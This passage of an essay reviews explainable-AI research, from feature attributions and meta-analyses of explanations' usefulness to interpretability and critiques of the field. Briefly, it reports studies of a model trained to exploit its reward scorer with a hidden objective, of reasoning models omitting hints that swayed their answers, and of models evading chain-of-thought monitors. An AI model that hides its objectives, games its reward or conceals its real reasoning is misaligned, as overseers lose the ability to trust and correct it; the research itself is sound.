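Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question and then running the model many times with altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect at least 90 per cent of the cases in which any of ten features matters, with no false alarms. That many runs should take little computing time for a bank's model of tabular data, although the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. This is a gain in faithfulness for one narrow question. It would probably be useful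 to applicants too, but the experiments did not involve any.

Later theorists have mostly changed the conditions a method must meet. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method obeying three common axioms must give roughly the same scores as multiplying each feature by its gradient, with an error that depends on how sharply the model curves. They therefore keep linearity, drop completeness, and build scores from the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it.

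The simplest version of their method scores a feature by averaging the model's output over all values of the other features. For x₁ · x₂ at (1,1), each feature scores 0.5. This replaces the choice of a reference customer with the choice to treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Without completeness, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem no longer applies, but the problem behind it can remain. With only one feature, there is nothing to average over, so the feature would still score 1 in both the rising and falling models above.

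*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry overlapping information, such as a risk estimate and the share of credit in use. Two equally accurate models can rely on different features. When a bank retrains its model, a ranking of those features by importance must therefore either change or be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves them unranked relative to each other. The paper proposes combining explanations from many models, which makes the ranking more stable but somewhat less faithful to the particular model used to refuse the applicant. A computer has checked the proofs, which rules out logical errors but does not show how often banks' models meet the assumptions.

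### Whether explanations improve decisions

A flawed explanation could still help someone make a better decision. The most recent meta-analysis devoted to this question, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), pools 33 studies from 27 papers in which people chose between fixed options, for example when judging whether a review was genuine. All the studies compared separate groups of people and measured how accurate their decisions were.

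Haag expresses each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The last column below restates this in more familiar terms, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Effect (95% interval) | The average person with explanations beats |
|---|---|---|
| AI predictions with explanations, against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | About 70% of people without help |
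| AI predictions with explanations, against predictions alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | About 54% of people with predictions alone |

Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the predictions. Even the small remainder may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects: 0.28 where the risk was high, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.05 where the risk was low, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these gaps could easily be due to chance.

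Results vary a lot around the average. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that, in a manufacturing task, experts who saw heat maps along with the AI's predictions had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts who saw only the predictions. Heat maps may be especially helpful in work like this because they direct experts to a spot they can check themselves.

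*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a more general account of when explanations help. It re-analysed two earlier experiments to measure how much each explanation added to what people could already work out from the case and the AI's prediction. In a task on detecting deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions. In a task on judging whether a text was positive or negative, they helped very little because they added almost nothing to what readers already knew. The paper suggests that designers first test people without explanations, then choose explanations that supply what is missing. Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 advice to fit explanations to the case at hand was similar in spirit.

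The evidence from generative AI looks more favourable, but it does not isolate what explanations add. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, and the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). These gains are measured against people without AI, so the difference could also come from better systems or easier tasks in the studies with explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

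They also found that people working with AI did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the two alone. Good explanations should help close that gap by showing people when to overrule the AI, but on average it has not yet closed.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. More trust is useful only if people trust the right predictions, and a correlation with overall trust cannot show whether they do.

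Newer explanations have produced at best a small gain in usefulness for the average decision. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output and studies that gave explanations only after the task, so the estimate does not cover learning or debugging. Most of the pooled studies also used post-hoc explanations, so we can't tell from them whether interpretable models, or the kind of justifications Swartout wanted, would do better.

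### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is in principle more likely to be faithful, because researchers examine the network's computation directly and can alter it to test their conclusions. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define its basic unit, the feature, as a direction in the space of a network's internal signals that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a curve in an image. Features in this sense belong to the network, not the input. Features connected by weights form a circuit, the smallest part of the network that performs a particular task. The main obstacle is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

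Sparse autoencoders are meant to overcome this. They rewrite each internal signal h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The list can contain tens of thousands of directions, but most weights are zero for any one signal because training penalises the total size of the weights a₁ to aₘ as well as the error in reconstructing h. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction and give it a tentative label, such as "late payments", which still needs testing.

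In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler tools, and the autoencoders did poorly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tried to detect concepts in a language model's internal signals on 113 datasets. They chose difficult conditions, with few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text, because features that match human concepts should help most in those conditions. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

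*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether the tools could steer a model towards a given concept. Asking the model in the prompt worked best. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was to subtract the average signal for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

These results are clearly negative for usefulness. They count less against faithfulness, since a correct description of a network need not make the best classifier. But if the features really were the units a model uses to represent concepts, they should have helped more.

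More favourable results come from tracing how features interact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. The team tested accounts like this by suppressing or activating features and observing whether the output changed as predicted.

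This explanation is more faithful than a heat map or a list of scores could be, because it describes intermediate steps and held up under attempts to disprove it. But the team obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of the computation.

There is also some evidence that newer methods are useful to developers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams who did not know this to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise does not show that they needed the autoencoders.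 A fairer test would compare them with similar teams that had everything except the interpretability tools.

None of these experiments involved the people affected by a model's decisions. A rejected applicant could do little with a diagram of a circuit unless someone used it to answer her question.

### Models that explain themselves

Language models have made conversation easy. An applicant can ask one why a bank might have refused her, ask what "revolving credit" means, and then say that she still doesn't understand. Moore and Swartout's program could respond to "Huh?" only because its designers had written the goals and strategies for its explanations. A language model can respond on almost any subject and rephrase its answer for a child or an accountant. Judged only by their form, these conversations are much closer to what the early researchers wanted than anything developed in between.

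The early program, however, had a record of its goals, whereas a language model's explanation of its own answer is only more generated text. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. But the team had found that the network used two paths that did not follow this method. The model had presumably learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, separately from learning how to add.

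Newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested whether the written reasoning includes what affected the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. If the hint changed a model's answer to C, a faithful account should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The accounts that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

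The result suggests that a lending model could refuse an applicant because of her postcode but give a plausible explanation based on her debts. Both models date from early 2025 and the hints were artificial, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. But the test shows that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence, so it is unsafe as the only evidence of why a model made a decision.

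Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) defend a more limited use of written reasoning in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but a harder task may require it to work through several steps in writing. When the researchers made tasks harder in this way, the models' written reasoning revealed much more of what they were doing. Written reasoning can therefore help a developer notice when a model is working towards something harmful. It is less reliable for detecting bias in a loan decision, because the decision may need no intermediate steps.

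Studies of how people respond to language models' explanations give little reason to expect the explanations to improve decisions. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) asked people to classify news articles, then showed them an AI's label and explanation. Participants changed 20 per cent of their decisions after a detailed explanation and 8 per cent after a brief one. These figures measure persuasion, which improves decisions only when the AI is right.

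*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the explanations did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy. People relied on the AI more, but their reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on its correct ones. Persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide.

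## The case that the field went backward, and the replies

People who say that XAI went backward may mean that researchers forgot what their predecessors had learned, that explaining black boxes after training was a mistake, or, most sweepingly, that the whole approach has failed and should be replaced. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations would be just as strong even if everyone who used SHAP had read Swartout.

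### Whether researchers forgot earlier work

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg made an early complaint in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017). The subtitle borrows from a book by Alan Cooper, who argued that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for themselves. Miller and colleagues thought AI researchers were making the same mistake with explanations, relying on their own idea of a good explanation and ignoring what psychologists and philosophers knew about how people explain things to each other.

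To test this, they examined the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Other people in the field had suggested the papers, so Miller and colleagues could not have picked ones that suited their argument. They set aside one of the 23 items, a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the rest to be about explainable AI. They then asked two questions about each:

- Did the paper cite research on human explanation that used data from experiments on people? Eleven papers did not and five did, including one that built its algorithm on such research. (The text gives a total of four, but the table gives five.) They could not settle the last case because they could not find the article it cited.
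- Did the researchers evaluate their own work with data from people? Four did and ten did not. The other three papers were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate.

Miller and colleagues concluded that experiments on people were rare. Four out of 14 is a higher share than in most later samples, but their list, which they described as a light scan, is too short to show a trend in either direction. They did not count how many of the papers cited MYCIN or XPLAIN, so their result is evidence that researchers neglected social science, but not that they forgot expert systems.

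They wanted researchers to use the finding that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. Someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window may be wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. "Because he was hot" is then a poor answer, since the heat would explain either choice. Similarly, telling a refused loan applicant about her low risk estimate does not help if she wants to know why her neighbour got a loan with the same estimate.

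Other findings are riskier to apply. People prefer simple explanations even to more probable ones, and Miller and colleagues suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful when the main goal is trust. A bank that followed this advice could give the applicant a satisfying reason that had little to do with its decision.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) argue most forcefully that the field has forgotten its earlier work. They write in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that recent work has often ignored more than 40 years of research on explanation, from expert systems to tutoring programs. In their account, a typical new project starts with an untested idea, such as that explanations should be simple, and ends with an algorithm that implements it, without anyone checking whether the idea was right or whether the algorithm helps anyone. Most of the resulting systems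 give every user the same kind of explanation, although researchers were already arguing in the 1980s for models of individual users.

Their own evidence weakens the case that the field went backward. They name several recent researchers who called for a basis in social and cognitive science, and their table of useful concepts cites newer work as well as old, including a 2017 paper on explanations that users can explore. The older ideas also need testing. One of the team, Lamia Alam, found that written rationales, the form closest to what early systems offered, did not make users of a simulated diagnosis program more satisfied. Explanations affected satisfaction and trust only at critical moments, when the program was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

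In the talk *Critical Thinking about AI and Explanation*, Clancey (2019) said that builders of expert systems in the 1970s treated explanation as an obvious requirement, and that his team used MYCIN's explanations every day to refine the program's medical knowledge. Yet 40 years later, the iPhone's Maps program could recommend a new route but could not show him afterwards how much time he had saved, which would have helped him decide whether to trust it next time.

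This example does not show that neural networks made explanation harder. A program that recommends the faster route must already have estimated how long each one takes, so Apple could presumably have added the feature. Clancey concedes that consumers might not care. The comparison is also too favorable to MYCIN, which covered a few kinds of infection and never entered routine use, whereas millions of people rely on Maps.

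For Clancey, the neglected lesson was mainly about how to design the whole system of people and machines, not about bringing back WHY and HOW. He argued that explanation cannot be a separate module, because what people need to understand depends on their work. A controller with seconds to decide needs something different from a planner with weeks. He blamed the Boeing 737 Max 8 crashes on inadequate methods of design, certification and training, and said an explanation module would not have prevented them. At NASA he had worked on simulations of how pilots, air traffic controllers and a collision-avoidance system affected one another.

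*Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Clancey and Hoffman, 2021) compares DARPA's programme with research on tutoring systems, and argues that tutoring researchers had learned a great deal about explanation and uncovered many of its difficulties. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) gives the example of the open learner model. Many tutoring programs, like GUIDON, keep a model of what each student knows. An open learner model lets the student see it, so she might discover that the program has rated her weak on fractions. Researchers who build these tools have to work out how to show people an AI system's conclusions about them, and a bank has to do the same for an applicant it refuses.

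DARPA did not ignore such advice. The psychology of explanation was one of its programme's three technical areas, alongside new explanation methods and their evaluation, according to XAITK, a toolkit from the programme. Clancey writes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he, Hoffman, Mueller and Gary Klein formed the subgroup that presented psychological models of explanation to the AI researchers. Several of the main critics were therefore officially responsible for telling DARPA's teams about relevant earlier work. The teams almost certainly knew about that work, though they may have made little use of it.

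Researchers also had good reasons not to copy the old methods. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, wants researchers to recover ideas from expert systems, but he accepts that learned models pose a harder problem. A list of a neural network's weights is unlikely to help anyone, even where a list of the rules a program applied might. Rule traces also had limits. MYCIN's were readable partly because its chains of reasoning were short, and Preece writes that they did little to help developers with the hardest bugs, which came from unexpected interactions between rules. Clancey recalls using the traces daily, which is consistent with Preece's account if they were good for finding a single faulty rule.

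Researchers also appear to have taken up some of the social science since 2017. Many papers cite Miller's longer review, and a number of newer systems answer "what if" questions.

"Neglected" is therefore a fairer word than "forgot". The citation maps show a gap between newer machine learning research and the work on expert systems, but researchers could have known about MYCIN and decided that it did not apply to them. The best-documented case of researchers not knowing about earlier work is the mechanistic interpretability community, which missed work that was only a few years old.

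Neglecting some early ideas did more harm than neglecting others. XPLAIN's justifications needed facts and principles that someone had written down, so researchers could not have reused its method on a trained neural network. But the early lessons about follow-up questions, differences between users, and traces that are accurate but unhelpful apply to every kind of AI system.

### Whether explaining black boxes was a step back

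Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation on three grounds: such an explanation cannot match the model everywhere, people affected by important decisions need the real reasons, and for many of those decisions a model that people can read predicts about as well as a black box. If all three hold, a bank that uses SHAP to explain a black box gives up an exact account of its decisions and gains little or no accuracy.

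Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, retell one of Rudin's examples. A method produced a heat map to explain why a photograph of a dog might be labelled "husky", and almost the same heat map to explain the label "flute" for the same photograph. Someone who saw only the "husky" map would probably have found it convincing.

*Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2024) goes further than Rudin. It argues that XAI researchers dealt with black boxes by changing what "explanation" means. The word used to mean an account of how a system reached its output, and now it often means a plausible rationale that a separate algorithm produces afterwards. Human-centred XAI researchers study what users need, but in the paper's view they cannot supply it while they remain committed to machine learning. The paper concludes that developers should build systems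 on explicit knowledge wherever people will need explanations, and use learned models for the rest.

They demonstrate this with two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, that help a man called Danny find his lost keys:

1. Danny types his request. The ground vehicle translates it into a formal representation of its meaning and adds a search plan to its agenda.
2. The plan has three preconditions. The vehicle must know what kind of object to look for, what it looks like and where Danny last saw it. Only the first is satisfied, so the vehicle asks Danny about the other two.
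3. The vehicle proposes the plan to the drone, which agrees, and they search the apartment zone by zone, reporting to each other after each zone.
4. When the vehicle finds the keys, it tells the drone and then Danny. It words the two messages differently, because the robots use compass directions while most people prefer phrases such as "behind the couch".

Panels on the screen show the agenda and the reasoning behind each step. For example, they show that the vehicle asked where Danny last saw the keys because the search plan required this information. MYCIN's WHY command answered the same sort of question in the 1970s, so the demonstration supports the claim that explicit knowledge makes some explanations easy. The wording of the two messages also shows some adaptation to the listener, which MYCIN lacked.

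The demonstration is much weaker evidence that this approach can replace machine learning. It covers one task in one simulated apartment, with search zones the designers had marked in advance, and the paper reports no test of whether the panels helped anyone. The panels also leave out the parts that use machine learning, such as how the robots move. Users would most need an explanation when the robot made a mistake, but if a learned vision system mistook the keys for a coin, a panel could report what the robot had identified without explaining why it was wrong.

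Nirenburg and colleagues support their case with the slow adoption of medical AI. American regulators had cleared 343 medical devices that used AI by June 2021, most of them for radiology, but according to the critic Gary Marcus, no radiologist had lost their job to AI by March 2022. The lack of explanations may be one reason, but hospitals also have to consider liability, cost and the many parts of a radiologist's job that involve no image analysis, and the figures don't distinguish between these causes.

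The main reply to both Rudin and Nirenburg is that their alternatives can't do some tasks. Experts have to put their knowledge into words before anyone can build a system like MYCIN, and no one has managed to write down how to recognise a face or translate a novel. Nirenburg and colleagues accept this for perception and movement, for which they use learned models. Rudin accepts a similar limit. In a 2026 paper, she, Moshkovitz and colleagues state that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but that large language models have no known equivalent that people can read. Post-hoc methods are often the only tools available in such cases.

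Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, call the division of models into transparent ones and black boxes false and harmful, because even ten parameters can make a simple model difficult to analyse, and real ones often have hundreds or thousands. They also warn that people may assume a readable model is correct and unbiased. Both points are fair, and the first also applies to a program with 450 medical rules. But a large points table still has an advantage over a neural network, because an applicant can check every number that affected her score, even if she could never understand the whole table.

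Another reply is that people also explain themselves after the fact. Preece, drawing on the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, writes that anyone who demands full transparency from a neural network is holding it to a higher standard than people. Clancey's physicians, who struggled to justify their own rules, illustrate this. But human explanations can also be false. Afroogh and colleagues mention people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when the real cause is which hand they favour. We tolerate such explanations from each other, but that doesn't show they are faithful. A bank can also choose a model whose reasoning is readable, an option it doesn't have with loan officers.

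Post-hoc explanation is also older than its critics and defenders sometimes suggest. Preece writes that early researchers did not distinguish it from transparency, because they thought they could achieve transparency. But Wick and Thompson's REX was already constructing separate explanations for an expert system in 1992, and its designers chose this approach even though they could have displayed the system's rules.

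Whether the turn to black boxes was a step back depends on what they replaced. A bank that swaps a points table for a black box of similar accuracy, and then explains the black box with attribution scores, gives its customers less faithful explanations than before. In that case Rudin is right. But the expert systems of the 1980s offered nothing comparable for photographs and ordinary language, so although an unreliable heat map of a working image classifier may be a poor explanation, it did not replace a better one.

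### Whether XAI has failed and needs replacing

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), Freiesleben and König complained that researchers kept proposing methods without stating their purpose, and promoted them with attractive heat maps or benchmarks of doubtful relevance. They wanted to make the field more rigorous. Afroogh and colleagues, a team of nearly 50 researchers from universities and companies, think such reform could make matters worse. They argue that XAI is paradoxical and that researchers should work on something else.

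Their target is narrower than the title suggests. They discuss only post-hoc explanations of complex models that aim to give users the right amount of trust. They exclude interpretable models, and they accept that developers can use XAI tools for debugging. Within those limits, they collect a good deal of evidence that explanations have not worked as intended:

- In a study of 457 clinicians who were diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. This figure combines the effects of the bias and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations did harm. It does show that they failed to protect the clinicians.
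- GPT-4 labelled news claims as reliable or unreliable and explained its labels. Among the correct labels, a quarter of the explanations gave incorrect reasons.
- People in another study trusted real explanations about as much as placebo explanations that contained no useful information.
- Heat maps of mammograms often highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, when the decision she faces is whether to order a biopsy.

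They also explain how a faithful attribution can mislead. Suppose a lender's model uses two numbers, x₁ = r + a and x₂ = a, where r is the applicant's ability to repay and a is an effect of age unrelated to repayment. The model calculates x₁ − x₂, which equals r, so its predictions are perfect. An attribution method will correctly show that the model depends on x₂ as much as on x₁. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it only to remove noise from x₁. But an applicant who learned that her age mattered could easily conclude that people her age are worse at repaying loans, which is false in this example.

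The attribution describes the model correctly, and the mistake is to treat it as a description of the world. Afroogh and colleagues think that XAI invites this mistake by using words such as "reasons" and "explanations", especially in medicine. They would hold explanations of scientific predictions to a scientific standard, such as Hempel and Oppenheim's model, in which an event follows logically from general laws and initial conditions. Miller and colleagues had advised XAI researchers to avoid that model because social scientists no longer consider it a valid account of how people explain things. Afroogh's team wants explanations to uncover causes, while Miller's wants them to answer people's questions.

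The more ambitious part of the paper claims to find two paradoxes. According to the first, an explanation that captures what a complex model does is too difficult for users, while one that users can follow must be incomplete or false, so XAI can never be both truthful and useful. Anyone who wants to explain a whole model at once does face this trade-off, but it is not a paradox, because people usually ask narrower questions. If an applicant asks whether an income of $3,000 would have changed the decision, the bank can run the model again with that income and tell her the result. That answer is simple, useful and exactly true of the model.

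The second paradox concerns proxy models, which are simpler models that imitate a black box. The argument runs as follows:

1. Call the black box M₁ and the proxy M₂.
2. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, then M₁ is no longer a black box and there was no need for a proxy.
3. If M₂ matches only in part, the relationship between the two is itself opaque, so people need a third model, M₃, to explain it.
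4. If M₃ is complete, it makes the whole arrangement unnecessary. If it is partial, people need M₄, then M₅, and so on without end.

Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. That set contains itself if and only if it does not. The argument about proxies has no such contradiction. Step 2 describes a success, since a bank with a readable and complete copy of its model could use the copy instead.

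Step 3 is mistaken, because a partial match does not require another model. Suppose a tree like the ones Craven and Shavlik extracted agrees with a bank's network on 95 of 100 loan applications. The bank can list the five exceptions and examine them without a second tree to explain the first. Afroogh and colleagues could reply that they require the internal processes to match as well as the outputs, because two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin made this point about race and age in the rearrest example. This is a good reason to be cautious about proxies, but it does not make them self-contradictory.

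In place of XAI, they propose a programme with four parts:

| Part | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Interactive AI | Experts test a system's outputs and certify its performance |
| AI epistemology | Researchers work out what counts as valid knowledge from AI |
| User-sensible AI | Designers adapt systems to particular groups of users |
| Model-centred interpretability | Researchers study models without claiming to explain the world |

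Doctors have safely prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials showed that it is effective. Afroogh and colleagues think people could rely on certified AI in the same way.

Certification would be valuable, but it would not replace explanation. A trial can show that a lending model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, but not what counted against a particular applicant or whether she is one of the other 5 per cent. Good performance also does not show that a model works for the right reasons. Afroogh and colleagues describe sepsis-prediction models that turned out to detect patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. Such a model could pass a test on patients from the same hospital and fail when the hospital changed its routine. Finding the problem in advance would require investigating what the model relied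 on, which is one of the things explanation methods are for.

Their argument is more persuasive when applied to AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in many steps and choose their own tools. An explanation of one output from one model reveals little about a failure that arose from several agents acting on each other's results. For these systems they recommend tamper-proof audit trails. These resemble MYCIN's history tree, but a record of which tools an agent used, and in what order, would not necessarily include the reason for each choice.

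Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a less drastic remedy. They would let work on new methods continue, and they exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. In their view, researchers usually invent a method before deciding what it should achieve or how to tell whether it has succeeded. They want the field to put more effort into definitions, the properties explanations should have, tests with people, and ways to act on an explanation.

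They consider the objection that deep learning also produced working methods long before it had a theory. They reply that deep learning researchers could measure their progress by how accurate predictions became, while XAI has no comparable measure. That is true of the field as a whole but less so of particular tasks. For example, sparse autoencoders have done poorly in tests against simpler tools, which gives researchers a reason to drop or change them even without an agreed definition of explanation.

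Biecek and Samek also see confusion in the field, but they attribute it to two groups with different aims. BLUE XAI, as they call it, serves customers, patients and other users, and focuses on responsibility, law, trust and ethics. RED XAI helps developers and researchers explore data and debug models. The names allude to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They argue that a good RED explanation can be as complicated as necessary if it is faithful and helps an expert question the model.

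This changes what counts as a failure. If a heat map for a chest X-ray highlights something outside the tumour, a BLUE researcher may blame the explanation, whereas a RED researcher would also suspect the model. Biecek and Samek also object when reviewers demand user studies for every new method, since the public will never see a tool meant for developers. But developers are users too, and researchers could test whether a tool helps developers find more faults. Biecek and Samek seem to accept this, because they say a good method should bring a measurable benefit.

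Biecek and Samek believe that RED XAI has received too little attention, while Miller and colleagues accused researchers of building explanations mostly for themselves. The two complaints are compatible because they rest on different evidence. Biecek and Samek looked at the goals discussed in highly cited reviews, and Miller and colleagues looked at how researchers designed and tested their methods. Review authors can write mostly about patients and customers while other researchers build tools that only a programmer could use. Moshkovitz and colleagues found demand for both kinds of explanation in their survey of 34 practitioners, of whom 20 wanted explanations to increase trust and 18 wanted them for debugging.

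Others regard the disagreements as normal for a developing field. In a 2024 manifesto, Longo and colleagues listed 27 open problems in XAI in nine categories. Such a list can help researchers coordinate their work, but it is weak evidence of maturity, since a field may have many open problems because it is advancing or has solved very few.

The evidence supports a limited version of the charge. Post-hoc explanations have so far done little to help ordinary users decide when to trust an AI system, which was a central aim of DARPA's programme. Neither that record nor the supposed paradoxes prove that they never can. The charge also does not cover debugging or the study of neural networks, which Afroogh and colleagues and Moshkovitz and colleagues both exclude from their main criticisms.

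### Older ideas in newer proposals

Preece tried to adapt an early design, the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which grew out of XPLAIN. In his version, a "system generator" replaces the framework's automatic programmer. The generator takes training data, expert knowledge, and instructions about the kinds of explanation the system must support, and produces both a neural network and an explicit model of the subject.

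In the simplest case, the explicit model is empty, and the system can only highlight the parts of an image that led to a label. A more advanced version uses a method by Ross and colleagues (2017), in which experts mark the features that should not affect a decision and training discourages the network from using them. A bank could mark an applicant's postcode, for example. A customer could then look up which features the experts considered relevant and ask what had influenced her own result.

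Preece describes the framework as largely conceptual. It lacks the most valuable part of the original, the record of why each step was in the program. Training a neural network adjusts its weights to reduce errors, so there are no such reasons to record. The explicit model can supply background knowledge, but nothing guarantees that the network's decisions follow from it.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argues that when a system gives a recommendation and then explains it, people have little to do except accept or reject the recommendation. He instead proposes "evaluative AI", which would present evidence for and against the options a person is considering. A loan officer inclined to refuse an application could ask what supports refusal and what counts against it, without first seeing the system's recommendation.

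Parts of this idea are much older. CENTAUR, an early expert system that Preece discusses, distinguished findings that fitted a hypothesis from those that contradicted it and those that no hypothesis could explain. By 1989 Langlotz and Shortliffe were working on programs that criticised a user's plan. Mueller and colleagues recommend such criticism as a way to make people think through a decision themselves. Modern learned models could offer this kind of help on many more subjects, but someone would still have to check that the evidence they presented was real and reflected what the models had learned.

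Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, similarly suggest that explanations would be more useful before a decision, while people and the AI are still working on the problem together. In their experiment, they marked risks on maps to explain drones' flight plans, and tested whether this taught people to work out which drone was better for a mission. These explanations came after the decision and had only a small effect. The researchers based their suggestion on reflection about these results, so explanations given before and after a decision still need to be compared directly.
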